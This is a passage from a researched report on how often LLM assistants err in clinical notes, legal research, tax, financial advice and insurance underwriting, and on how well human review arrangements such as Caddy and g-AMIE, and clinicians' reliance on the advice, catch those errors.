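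The lower figure is more useful to a hospital that wants to know how often a scribe writes something demonstrably false, and the higher one to a hospital that wants to know how many notes need editing. The doctors seem to have applied something closer to the looser standard, since they saw 13 candidates that the panel had rejected and judged all of them to be genuine errors. But they accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw in total, so they may have been inclined to agree with whatever the researchers showed them.

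The strict standard also favours errors that are easy to prove. The panel upheld 25% of candidate fabrications but only 6% of candidate omissions. A reviewer can check for a fabrication by searching the transcript, but she has to judge whether a missing fact belonged in the note. Omissions made up 23% of the errors in this audit, against 54% to 86% in the earlier audits by human reviewers that the researchers use for comparison. The panel upheld only 4.5% of the candidates in which a scribe had turned a plan or possibility into a fact, like the ECG that the patient still had to arrange. Fox and colleagues think their count understates this kind of error most.

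### From sentences to documents

Some published error rates look far lower. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had 50 doctors check 450 LLM-written notes sentence by sentence. Two doctors checked each note, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. They found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%). The notes also left out relevant content from 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%).

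These rates are per sentence, but a doctor signs a whole note, and the notes averaged about 29 sentences. If each sentence has a probability p of being wrong and errors are independent, the chance that a note of n sentences contains at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1.47% and n at 29, that is about 35%. The consultation transcripts averaged about 110 sentences, so the same calculation gives a 98% chance of at least one omission.

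In practice errors cluster, so they affect fewer notes than they would if spread evenly. Asgari and colleagues pooled 25 notes from each of 18 versions of their system, and one version produced 25 major hallucinations while another produced only one. The 450 notes contained 191 hallucinated sentences in total, so the true share of notes with a hallucination is at most 42%.

Most of the errors were minor. The doctors called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. About one major hallucination occurred for every five notes, and about two major omissions for every three. Asgari and colleagues cite an estimate that notes written by humans also contain at least one error and four omissions on average.

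Both studies drew on the same collection of British recordings. On those recordings, Fox and colleagues found at least one error in 43% of notes, not far from the 35% calculated above. This might be a coincidence, because the two teams tested different systems and counted different things. Fox and colleagues also point out that the earlier study, like much of this research, came from people affiliated with a vendor. Still, both studies could be right, even though "1.47%" and "one note in three" seem incompatible when seen on their own.

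In a study by Williams and colleagues, reviewers found a hallucination in 42% of the emergency summaries written by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and an omission in 47%. Only 33% had no errors. The most common hallucination occurred because the researchers had removed identifying details from the notes and the model filled in the gaps. On a scale of potential harm from 0 to 7, the average error scored 0.57. The worst error, which scored 6, attributed a patient's vertigo to a likely stroke when the actual diagnosis was a migraine.

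The same arithmetic applies to legal research. In the test by Das and colleagues, one system based on GPT-5 had the lowest rate of unsupported claims about the GDPR, at 1.5%. It also gave the longest answers, at about 18 claims each, so the formula predicts that 24% of its answers would contain an unsupported claim, and the measured share was 20%. Across all the systems, most of the flawed answers had exactly one such claim, which in an answer of that length leaves the reviewer to find one unsupported claim among 17 supported ones.

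### Error rates in law, tax, finance and insurance

The best-known error rates for legal research tools are now mostly out of date. LawNext (2024) reported that Stanford researchers found Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of their queries and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%, partly because Westlaw's answers were longer. Both products used retrieval-augmented generation, which some vendors had advertised as a cure for hallucination. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that the Stanford study did not cover the companies' newer products, CoCounsel and Protégé, which came out in 2025.

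In a newer test, Das and colleagues built eight research systems from two search methods and four models. Between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one unsupported claim, depending on the system and the body of law in question. The systems were experimental, and the best model in them, GPT-5, is more than a year old.

Vals AI tested real products on 200 questions. When they gave an answer, three legal research tools were accurate 78% to 81% of the time, and ChatGPT was accurate 80% of the time. These are good results, but the sample makes the industry look a little better than it is, because vendors could withdraw before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private.

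Newer models are not always better at citing cases. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share that did not match a real case fell from around 25% in the oldest models to 1.23% in a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% in GPT-5.1. These figures include invented cases and mismatched names, but not real cases that the model misdescribed. The documents averaged about 11 citations, so if errors are independent, GPT-5.1's rate would put at least one fake citation in roughly half of all drafts.

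Court records can't replace these tests. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The tracker includes only errors that somebody caught, and nobody knows the total number of AI-assisted filings.

*Law And Order* (2026) tests seven current models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, on tax returns for 2025. The models translate the tax rules into a program that computes the return, and the system repairs the program when it fails. With this help, the best model scored 100% on every measure, while the other six ranged from 0% to 95% on the strictest measure. An accountant who types the same case into an ordinary chatbot shouldn't expect those results.

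Assistants appear to do much worse at financial advice, but the evidence is weaker. The British fintech firm Saturn put 121 financial questions to 18 models. They did not answer correctly 57% of the time, according to Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*. The figure rose to 88% for complex questions, according to Chen (2026), in *Your AI Advisor Is Wrong 57% of the Time*. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly old model, gave pension advice that could have led to a £17,500 tax charge. A Gemini model wrongly told a borrower that pausing mortgage payments would not affect their credit score.

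Saturn counted incomplete answers as well as incorrect ones, so the 57% mixes omissions with false statements. As with the scribes, the number depends heavily on how much an answer must include to count as complete. The test also looked at general models and the risk to consumers. An adviser's assistant that can read the client's file might do better.

*Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* (Dsouza, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in a simulated insurer with its own database and guidelines, built at the company Snorkel AI with help from qualified underwriters. The models helped a simulated underwriter with 300 tasks, such as deciding whether a business qualified for cover. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, got about 90% right, and the two worst got 30%. Success was up to 20% lower when a model had to get the same task right on repeated tries, so an underwriter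 who has seen the assistant handle a case correctly can't assume it will do so again.

When asked to recommend products, two of the smaller models, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano, named products that were not in the insurer's guidelines 58% to 66% of the time. They had the guidelines but used general knowledge of the industry instead. An experienced underwriter might recognise such a product from elsewhere in the market and not suspect an error. To catch it, she would have to check the recommendation against her own company's list.

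## How is review organised, and how many errors can it remove?

Whether the underwriter makes that check depends partly on how her firm organises its review. Sometimes only the person who asked the question looks at the answer, while in other cases a supervisor or a doctor has to approve it, perhaps hours later and without having spoken to the client. A reviewer can only catch errors that show up in what she sees, so each arrangement lets different errors through.

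### Asking, relaying and signing

Axlerod uses the simplest arrangement, in which the insurance agent is the only reviewer. When a customer phones, the agent types a question, reads the reply and passes it on. She has a few seconds to decide while the customer waits. The customer hears only what she chooses to say, so any wrong answer that looks normal can get through.

One of Axlerod's features could make this worse. Bradley and colleagues explain that an agent can ask about "this policy" without typing a number, and the chatbot will use the policy open on her screen. If the last caller's policy is still open, the reply will be accurate but about the wrong person, and her question won't contain a name that might alert her to the mistake.

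When the assistant drafts a document, the professional usually has more time to review it. The Money Advice Trust, a British debt charity, uses AI to draft letters confirming what an adviser has told a client. The adviser reads the draft, changes what she wants and sends it. The trust's *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters* reports that two pilots produced over 500 letters. More than 45% were ready to send without changes, and another 47% needed only small edits taking less than two or three minutes.

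Those figures count edits, so a letter with a wrong payment date still counts as ready to send if the adviser skims past it. As with a scribe's note, what she catches depends on how well she remembers the conversation. The client was there too and might notice an error, but only after the letter had gone out.

### Caddy: a supervisor approves the answer

Citizens Advice is a network of local organisations in England and Wales that gives free advice on problems such as debt, benefits and energy bills. Its trainee advisers used to message a supervisor when a case was too hard, but as demand grew the supervisors couldn't keep up. Caddy, an LLM assistant developed with the UK government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), drafts answers for the supervisors to check. Because Caddy serves trainees, this is more like a firm supervising junior staff than a licensed professional checking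 the output of her own tool.

Stanford Justice Innovation's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* describes the process:

1. A client explains a problem, and the adviser types a question into Caddy.
2. Caddy searches two trusted websites, the government's GOV.UK and Citizens Advice's own guidance, and drafts an answer with links.
3. A supervisor reads the draft. She approves it with a thumbs up or rejects it with a thumbs down, and can add edits or extra context.
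4. If she approves, the adviser gets the answer and her comments, and explains it to the client in his own words.

*Introducing Caddy*, the developers' documentation, adds that the adviser cannot see the answer until the supervisor has reviewed it. The adviser therefore cannot read out an unchecked draft while the client waits.

The supervisor knows more than the trainee, but she sees only the adviser's question, not the client. Suppose a client asks about a benefit for people on low incomes, and the adviser forgets to mention that the client lives with a partner. Caddy's answer could be wrong for this client even though it correctly answers the question, and the supervisor couldn't tell. In the pilot, vague or incomplete questions led to worse answers. The adviser can also introduce errors after the review when he rephrases the approved answer, and nobody checks what he tells the client.

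Citizens Advice tried Caddy in six local offices for four to six weeks. UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* reports that advisers used it in over 1,000 calls, and that 80% of its answers were good enough to pass on without revision, usually within four minutes. Advisers with Caddy were more than twice as likely as a control group to say they were confident in their advice. They were also one and a half times as likely to say they could resolve the client's problem. *Frontline services*, a UK government page, describes the trial as randomised and says that Caddy halved response times. (Stanford Justice Innovation gives the fall as 10 minutes to 4, which is 60%.)

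The trial measured speed and how the advisers felt. An adviser has good reason to feel confident in a wrong answer if a supervisor has approved it.

The 80% is an approval rate, although Stanford Justice Innovation treats it as Caddy's accuracy. Suppose supervisors review 1,000 answers, approve 800 and never reject a correct one. If 200 of the answers were wrong, the supervisors caught them all. If 400 were wrong, they caught only half, and a quarter of the approved answers are wrong. The approval rate is 80% in both cases, so someone would have to check a sample of approved answers independently to find out how many errors the supervisors missed. The reported results include no such check.

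The supervisors also became a bottleneck. Some advisers asked to approve low-risk answers themselves, and Citizens Advice was exploring this for experienced staff. It also hoped to build a bank of vetted answers that people could use without another review, although these can go out of date when the rules change. In early 2025, supervisors still reviewed every draft, according to SCVO's *Building Caddy* (2025). By the time of *Frontline services*, Caddy was in over 40 offices and sent its answers for human checks "when needed". If that wording is accurate, some answers now reach advisers without a supervisor's approval.

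### g-AMIE: a doctor approves the plan later

Google's researchers have tested a version of this for medicine, in which the AI talks to the patient and a doctor approves the advice afterwards. The system is called g-AMIE, short for "guardrailed" Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, describe how it works:

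1. The patient chats with g-AMIE by text. It asks about symptoms and medical history, but it may not offer a diagnosis or recommend treatment. A second AI agent screens each reply for such advice before the patient sees it.
2. g-AMIE writes a clinical note with its likely diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient.
3. Later, a doctor opens the case on a screen that shows the transcript, the note and the message side by side. She can edit the note and the message.
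4. She either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. Until then, the patient has received no diagnosis or plan.

The researchers tested this with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. They ran each scenario three times, once with g-AMIE, once with a doctor who had about five years' experience or less, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human interviewers had to follow the same rule against giving advice. Twenty doctors with more experience then reviewed the notes and messages without knowing who or what had written them, and 19 other doctors rated the results.

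The reviewing doctors accepted g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios. The rate was the same for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and 80% for the less experienced doctors. Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation, though the consultation times came from an earlier study. According to an automated scorer, g-AMIE's top diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 53.3% for the less experienced doctors and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. All three groups of clinicians were doing an unfamiliar task designed around an AI, so these results are a poor guide to how well they do their normal jobs. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study.

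The reviewing doctor's edits improved g-AMIE's diagnostic quality in 4 of the 60 scenarios and reduced it in 13. Edits to the human interviewers' notes helped more often, in 17% to 20% of scenarios. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that this could be regression towards the mean, because g-AMIE's diagnoses started out better and so had more room to get worse. Some edits added useful information that a diagnosis rating would not measure, such as when the patient should seek urgent care. Even so, in 43.3% of scenarios the independent raters judged that the doctor had not edited g-AMIE's message appropriately.

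The transcript helps reviewers catch some errors. In one case, g-AMIE missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and then gave too little weight to an inflamed gallbladder as the cause. A doctor can catch this kind of error by comparing the note with the transcript. The reviewers generally corrected facts that g-AMIE had got wrong.

But the transcript doesn't contain answers to questions g-AMIE never asked. Examiners had listed ten warning signs for each scenario, and g-AMIE covered 64% of them on average, more than either human group. A good clinician wouldn't need to ask about all ten. Still, if g-AMIE skipped an important one, the reviewing doctor would have to notice the omission and then request a new consultation. In interviews, the reviewing doctors said they wanted more flexible ways to contact the patient.

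### Watching live, and checking only some of the work

A doctor can also watch the conversation as it happens. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tried this with a related version of AMIE and 100 real patients at a Boston clinic. Each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment, while a doctor followed by screen sharing. The doctor could stop the chat for any of four reasons, including potential harm to the patient. The doctors never had to stop a chat. They spoke up three times, but only once to correct a mistake, after AMIE said that a past operation was still to come.

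The clinician who saw the patient next was meant to read the transcript and a summary before the appointment. In 16 of the 60 surveys that clinicians returned (27%), they said they had not had a chance to do so. This was probably harmless, because the appointment still went ahead and the clinician could ask the patient everything again. If clinicians missed the reading as often where it was the only check, more than a quarter of the outputs would get no review.

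Live review needs a doctor for every conversation. The health company Alan relaxes this requirement slightly for its chatbot, Mo. A general practitioner has 15 minutes to rate each of Mo's replies and can edit a reply or take over the conversation, according to Vedadi and colleagues. A patient might act on a wrong reply in those 15 minutes, but the doctor can still correct it the same day.

Other systems save time by sending only some cases to an expert. ASHABot answers questions from community health workers in India, who have a few weeks' training. If it can't answer a question, it sends it to nurse-midwives, who vote on an answer. This works when the system detects that it can't answer, but if it gives a wrong answer instead, the midwives don't see it.

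For this reason, *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes several triggers for review. Some concern the model's behaviour, such as citations that don't support the claim or answers that change when the question is repeated. Others concern the case, such as a rare disease or a very sick patient. Case triggers are useful because they don't depend on the model detecting its own mistake. Neither kind would catch Axlerod returning the wrong Maria Silva, since a policy lookup is routine and the model might well give the same wrong answer twice.

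Finally, a firm can audit a sample of finished work. Some doctors already supervise nurse practitioners by reviewing a selection of their charts or prescriptions. The audit comes too late to help the clients in the sample, unless someone contacts them. But an auditor can take as long as she needs. She can also check cases that the original reviewer approved, so auditing is the only one of these arrangements that routinely produces evidence about missed errors.

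### How many errors are left after review?

A simple formula shows what review can achieve. Suppose an assistant produces N outputs and a share e of them are wrong. Reviewers catch and fix a share d of the wrong ones, which is the detection rate. They also spoil a share f of the correct ones, by changing a right answer to a wrong one. The number of wrong outputs left is then:

N[e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f]

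The first part counts the assistant's errors that reviewers missed, and the second counts errors that reviewers introduced.

Axlerod answered 6.8% of its test questions wrongly, so 1,000 answers would contain about 68 errors. Nobody has measured d or f for insurance agents, so the values in this table are only illustrative.

| Detection rate (d) | Errors left if f = 0 | Errors left if f = 1% |
|---|---|---|
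| No review | 68 | 68 |
| 35% | 44 | 54 |
| 65% | 24 | 33 |
| 90% | 7 | 16 |

Even a very low f matters because the assistant gives far more correct answers than wrong ones. At f = 1%, reviewers introduce about 9 errors per 1,000 answers. If they also catch 90% of the assistant's errors, more than half of the remaining errors are ones the reviewers introduced.

The g-AMIE study suggests that f can be above zero, since edits reduced diagnostic quality in 21.7% of scenarios. That figure shouldn't go into the formula, though, because an edit can lower the quality rating without making a right diagnosis wrong. For a policy number, f is probably tiny, because an agent has little reason to replace a correct number. It is likely to be higher for judgements, where the reviewer may simply disagree.

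Review reduces the number of errors only if ed is greater than (1 − e)f. Axlerod's error rate varies a lot by task. It got the bill plan wrong in 0.7% of cases. With d at 90% and f at 1%, review would raise the number of errors per 1,000 cases from about 7 to about 11. When Axlerod looked up policy numbers, it was wrong 19.3% of the time, and the same reviewers would cut the errors per 1,000 from 193 to about 27. An agency with limited time should therefore spend it on the policy numbers. The formula counts all errors equally, however, so a firm might still want to check for a rare error that could ruin a client.

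The overall detection rate has to include errors in outputs that nobody reads. If a reviewer skips 27% of outputs, as clinicians in the AMIE surveys said they had, and catches 90% of the errors in the rest, she catches only about 66% of all errors.

Adding a second reviewer helps if they catch errors the first one missed. Suppose a supervisor and then an adviser review the work, and each would catch 65% of the 68 errors working alone. The supervisor's review leaves about 24. The adviser's review reduces that to about 8 if the two reviewers' misses are unrelated, but removes none if the adviser misses exactly the same errors as the supervisor.

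The formula also shows why small audits can mislead. If 24 of 1,000 approved answers are wrong, an auditor who checks 50 at random would find about one error on average. About 30% of the time she would find none, and the firm might conclude that its review caught every error.

### Two rates that accuracy hides

A detection rate does not show whether the reviewer knew the right answer before she saw the wrong one. This matters a great deal when an assistant advises on a judgement such as a diagnosis, because the advice has misled a doctor who gave up a correct diagnosis, whereas a doctor who never knew the answer has failed to learn it from the review.

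To separate these cases, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, have each person answer twice, once before seeing the advice and once after. They then calculate two rates:

- **Relative AI reliance** covers the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right. It is the share in which the person adopted the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance** covers the cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which the person kept the right answer.

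Both should be as close to 100% as possible. Both exclude cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because there is no way to tell whether the person relied on the AI or their own judgement.

Overall accuracy mixes the two. Suppose an expert and a model each judge the same 1,000 cases. Both are right in 700 and both are wrong in 50. Only the model is right in 200, and only the expert is right in the other 50. Working alone, the expert gets 75% right.

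Two experts who start from that position can reach the same accuracy in different ways. Anna adopts the model's answer in 60% of the cases where it could correct her, and never gives up a right answer. She gains 120 cases and ends at 87%. Ben adopts the model's answer in 85% of the cases where it could correct him, but he also adopts its answer every time it is wrong and he was right. He gains 170 cases, loses 50, and also ends at 87%. A hospital that looked only at accuracy would rate them as equally good reviewers and miss that Ben never resists a wrong answer from the model.

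The same thing happens in real data. In the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 100 members of the public judged whether hotel reviews were fake, with plain advice from an AI that was right half the time. Their accuracy barely changed, going from 55.5% to 53.9%. They adopted the right answer in only 30% of the cases where the AI could have corrected them, and abandoned a right answer in 28% of the cases where the AI was wrong. Experts can show a similar pattern even when their overall accuracy rises. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, found that an LLM raised doctors' accuracy on dermatology questions from 70.8% to 82.6%, but both reliance rates were only about 64%.

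Neither rate can realistically reach 100%, because wrong advice sometimes looks exactly like right advice, and a sensible expert will follow it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore compares people with the best result anyone could get by combining the expert's information with the AI's. This standard is fairer to the expert, but a wrong answer harms the client whether or not it was reasonable to accept it.

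Most of the arrangements described earlier cannot produce these rates, because nobody records the professional's own answer before showing them the assistant's. The agent who uses Axlerod has no guess about the policy number. The reviewing doctors in the g-AMIE study saw its diagnosis before giving their own. A firm that wants to know how often the assistant leads its staff to abandon correct answers has to record their answers first.

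### When the expert and the model make the same mistake

In the invented example, Anna's relative self-reliance is 100%, but she still lets through half of the model's wrong answers. The model is wrong in 100 cases, and she was wrong too in 50 of them. Neither reliance rate includes these shared errors.

If experts and models made their mistakes independently, shared errors would be fairly rare. Amoei and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical hospital that tests a model on 1,000 cases:

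| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 |

In the example, the clinicians err in 9.5% of the 1,000 cases and the model in 7.5%. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in 9.5% × 7.5% = 0.71% of cases, or about 7. Both are wrong in 1.5%, or 15 cases, 2.1 times as many.

The model makes 75 errors, and the clinicians know the right answer in 60 of those cases. If they rely on their own knowledge, they can catch at most 80% of the model's errors, however careful they are. If their errors were independent of the model's, the limit would be about 90%. They could exceed this limit only by looking up answers they already agree with.

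Human reviewers and LLMs probably make some of the same errors, because some cases are hard for both and because LLMs learn largely from text that people wrote, so they may pick up the same habits of thought. Amoei and colleagues point to a 1986 software engineering experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a program failed together far more often than chance would predict. But they also cite a study of 2,133 medical cases in which doctors' errors differed more from LLMs' errors than different LLMs' errors did from each other. This favours a human reviewer over a second LLM, though it doesn't show that doctors' errors are independent of the model's.

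The overlap can also grow when the two work together. In an analysis of 58 cases that Amoei and colleagues cite, the model's list contained all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the model answered after the clinician, but only 3% of the time when it answered first. If a doctor includes her suspected diagnosis in the question, the model's agreement may therefore be very weak evidence that she is right.

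The counts that Chanda and colleagues report from the dermatology experiment imply that the doctor and the model were both wrong in 44 of 736 decisions, when independent errors would have produced about 27. The doctor did not end up with the right answer in any of the 44. These were exam questions, and several doctors often answered the same one, so a few hard questions may account for much of the overlap.

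Amoei and colleagues propose that every hospital measure the overlap on its own cases before it adopts a model. Clinicians would first record a diagnosis and plan without help. The hospital would run a fixed version of the model on the same information, score both against a reference standard chosen in advance, and fill in a table like the one above. It would then repeat the exercise with clinicians using the model, since working together may change the errors. The hospital would also set a limit on overlap beforehand. They suggest 1.2 times the number of shared errors expected if the errors were independent, with a stricter limit for cases where an error could cause serious harm.

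Shared errors are rare, so the audit needs a very large number of cases. At the example's error rates, a clinician and model whose errors were independent would share about 7 errors, on average, in a 1,000-case audit, and the limit is between 8 and 9. Chance could easily move the count by more than that difference, so the hospital would have to find no more than 2 shared errors to be confident that the true rate is below the limit. The pair would therefore pass only 3% of the time. With 20,000 cases, they would pass 60% of the time.

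A 1,000-case audit can still expose a bad match, as it would with the hypothetical hospital's model, but it can almost never show that a match is good. Few hospitals could establish the correct diagnosis in 20,000 cases, and a six-person insurance agency couldn't do the equivalent. The hospital would also have to repeat the audit after every significant model update, and vendors may update their models often. Amoei and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody has published such a table for a hospital's own clinicians and cases.

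Their proposal includes a cheaper step that doesn't need a large sample. When the clinician and the model disagree, the case goes to an uninvolved second clinician, so that neither answer is accepted by default. This should catch some of the 60 cases in which only the model is wrong, including some where the first clinician would have accepted the model's answer. It won't help with the 15 shared errors if both gave the same wrong answer, because those cases wouldn't go to a second clinician.

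## Do clinicians reject wrong advice from an LLM?

Sending disagreements to a second clinician only helps if the first clinician disagrees with the model when the model is wrong. In several experiments since 2025, clinicians rejected between about 20% and 90% of the wrong advice they saw from an LLM, depending on who they were and how the LLM presented its answer. These experiments used written cases, sometimes with scans, so the clinicians could not examine patients or order tests.

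### Planted errors in three of six cases

Qazi and colleagues (2026), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on LLMs that covered how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using conventional resources and, if they chose, recommendations from GPT-4o. Half the physicians got recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

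Three other physicians, who did not know which group an answer came from, scored the reasoning on each case, including the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for those with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points.

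These averages cover all six cases, but the advice was wrong in only three, so they understate the effect of the wrong advice. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both had good advice, the gap on the other three was twice as large, or roughly 28 points on the reasoning score and 37 points on the first-choice diagnosis. That assumption could be wrong, for example if physicians who noticed an error also stopped trusting the good advice.

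The effect was probably larger among physicians who read the flawed advice. About 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a publication for practising doctors. If the other 30%, who never saw the planted errors, were unaffected, the 28-point gap becomes about 40 points among those who did.

Even so, physicians put the right diagnosis first in roughly 62% of the cases with flawed advice, according to an estimate from the unadjusted scores that assumes the six cases were about equally hard. Some physicians must have spotted the error, and others may never have looked at the advice.

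The 20-hour course did not fully protect these physicians from wrong LLM advice. It may still have helped, but every participant took it, so there is no untrained group for comparison.

### Is this automation bias?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu dispute the trial's interpretation, arguing that the result resembles the known effect of any wrong information on a diagnosis and need not be automation bias. A referral letter that suggests the wrong disease, for example, can also mislead a doctor.

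The objection seems right about what the trial can show. In its registration, *Trust or Verify*, the researchers set out to measure "the extent and patterns of automation bias". But both groups got their advice from ChatGPT, and only the correctness of that advice differed. The comparison therefore measures the effect of wrong advice, but not whether the advice had any extra effect because it came from a machine.

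To decide between the two readings, researchers would need another group that received the same wrong suggestions, word for word, but believed a human colleague had written them. If that group did just as badly, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu would be right. If physicians followed the errors more often when they were attributed to ChatGPT, that would be evidence of automation bias.

Warning doctors about trusting machines makes sense if they defer to machines in particular. But if a confident wrong suggestion from any source misleads them just as much, such warnings may achieve little, and a hospital would do better to withhold the LLM's suggestion until the doctor has formed her own view.

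A group without advice would show whether flawed advice left the physicians worse off than working alone. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) describes a trial that had such a group. Its 58 physicians also reviewed six cases, and they averaged 71.4% with an LLM and 42.6% with only conventional resources. If the physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues would also have scored about 43% alone, then the group with flawed advice, at 73.3%, did much better than it would have without it. This is only a possibility, because the cases and scoring may have differed, but the 14-point difference doesn't rule it out.

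An older trial, from 2023, did find that wrong advice was worse than none. It used AI models that predicted the cause of a patient's respiratory failure, not LLMs. Clinicians were 73% accurate without AI, according to AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety. Their accuracy fell to 61.7% with systematically biased predictions and rose only to 63.9% when explanations were added, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. The trial measured accuracy without AI, but it too lacked a group that got the same wrong advice from a person.

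### When a citation seems to support the wrong answer

Recording each physician's own answer first is another way to get a baseline, and Chanda and colleagues, at the German Cancer Research Center, did this in their dermatology experiment. Their 46 physicians came from 21 countries, and 20 of them had at least ten years of experience after their residency. The assistant, called CORA, searched clinical guidelines and a dermatology textbook, and its answers cited the passages it had used. Each physician worked through 16 multiple-choice questions in three steps:

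1. The physician chose an answer alone.
2. CORA's answer appeared with its cited passages, and the physician judged whether each passage supported that answer. The instructions were to do this regardless of whether the answer seemed correct.
3. The physician kept or changed the original answer.

CORA used an open-weight model, Llama-4 Scout, and its errors occurred naturally; the researchers planted none. The invitation did not mention that some answers would be wrong, and nobody told the physicians afterwards which ones were.

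In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. The physician kept the right answer in 31 of these (the relative self-reliance of about 64% mentioned earlier) and gave it up in 17. Overall accuracy still rose by about 12 points, so the physicians gained much more from CORA than they lost.

The detection rate was lower than that. CORA was wrong in 92 decisions, including the 44 shared errors, and the physicians' final answer was right in only 31 of them (34%). In some of the others, the physicians may have rejected CORA's answer without reaching the correct one.

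People sometimes change a right answer just because someone asks them to think again. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate this effect from CORA's influence, but their counts give a hint. Physicians who started with the right answer switched to a wrong one in 17 of 48 decisions (35%) when CORA was wrong, compared with 6 of 473 (about 1%) when CORA was also right. The comparison isn't perfect, because CORA's agreement would have reassured some physicians, but second thoughts alone probably explain few of the 17 switches.

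What the physicians thought of the citations made a large difference:

| The physician's view of the citations | CORA right, physician first wrong: switched to the right answer | CORA wrong, physician first right: gave up the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

Physicians resisted wrong answers in 23 of 25 cases when no citation seemed to support the answer, but in only 8 of 23 when one did.

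The 23 of 25 is weaker evidence of error detection than it looks, because physicians who saw no support mostly kept their own answer whoever was right. The same row of the table shows that they also failed to reach the right answer in 33 of the 50 cases where CORA could have corrected them. Physicians who saw apparent support mostly switched to CORA's answer, 77% of the time when this helped and 65% when it hurt. So the physicians seem to have used the citations to decide whether to trust CORA at all, and once a citation had satisfied them, they were not very good at telling a right answer from a wrong one.

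Trusting the citations was still sensible on average. In the 192 questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 93% of the time when a majority thought the citations supported its answer and 66% of the time when a majority did not. But a passage can discuss the right disease and the right drug without establishing the answer. If CORA says that a cream is the first treatment for a type of rosacea, and the cited passage says only that the cream treats rosacea, a busy doctor may well accept the answer.

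### Why this is an association, and a shaky one

The experiment doesn't establish that citations cause doctors to accept wrong answers. The physicians rated the citations themselves after seeing CORA's answer, and nobody assigned supportive citations to some physicians and unsupportive ones to others.

The cause could therefore run the other way, with a physician's confidence determining both her rating of the passage and her final answer. A physician who is unsure of her answer may already be inclined to accept CORA's, and so read the passage generously. Another who is certain that CORA is wrong will look for a flaw in its evidence and find one. The questions could also matter, because wrong answers that are close to the truth are likely both to come with relevant passages and to fool people even when no passage is shown.

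An experiment could settle this by randomly pairing right and wrong answers with a passage that proves the answer, one that only matches its topic, one that contradicts it, or no passage. Chanda and colleagues propose a similar experiment.

The counts are also very small, so a single decision in the group of 23 changes that group's result by more than four percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is 17% to 53% for the 8 of 23, and 79% to 100% for the 23 of 25. These intervals are far apart, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the true gap could be much smaller or larger than 57 points.

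Even these intervals may be too narrow. The researchers calculated them by resampling physicians, which accounts for some physicians resisting wrong advice more than others, but not for several physicians answering the same question. If two or three especially convincing wrong answers produced most of the 15 reversals, a different set of questions could give quite different results.

### Doubting the advice and accepting it anyway

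In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) recruited 59 registered nurses and 9 physicians through an online panel, which did not independently verify their credentials. Each participant saw 21 short cases with an LLM's diagnosis and recommendation, and chose whether to accept or reject the recommendation. The researchers had deliberately made 11 of the 21 recommendations wrong.

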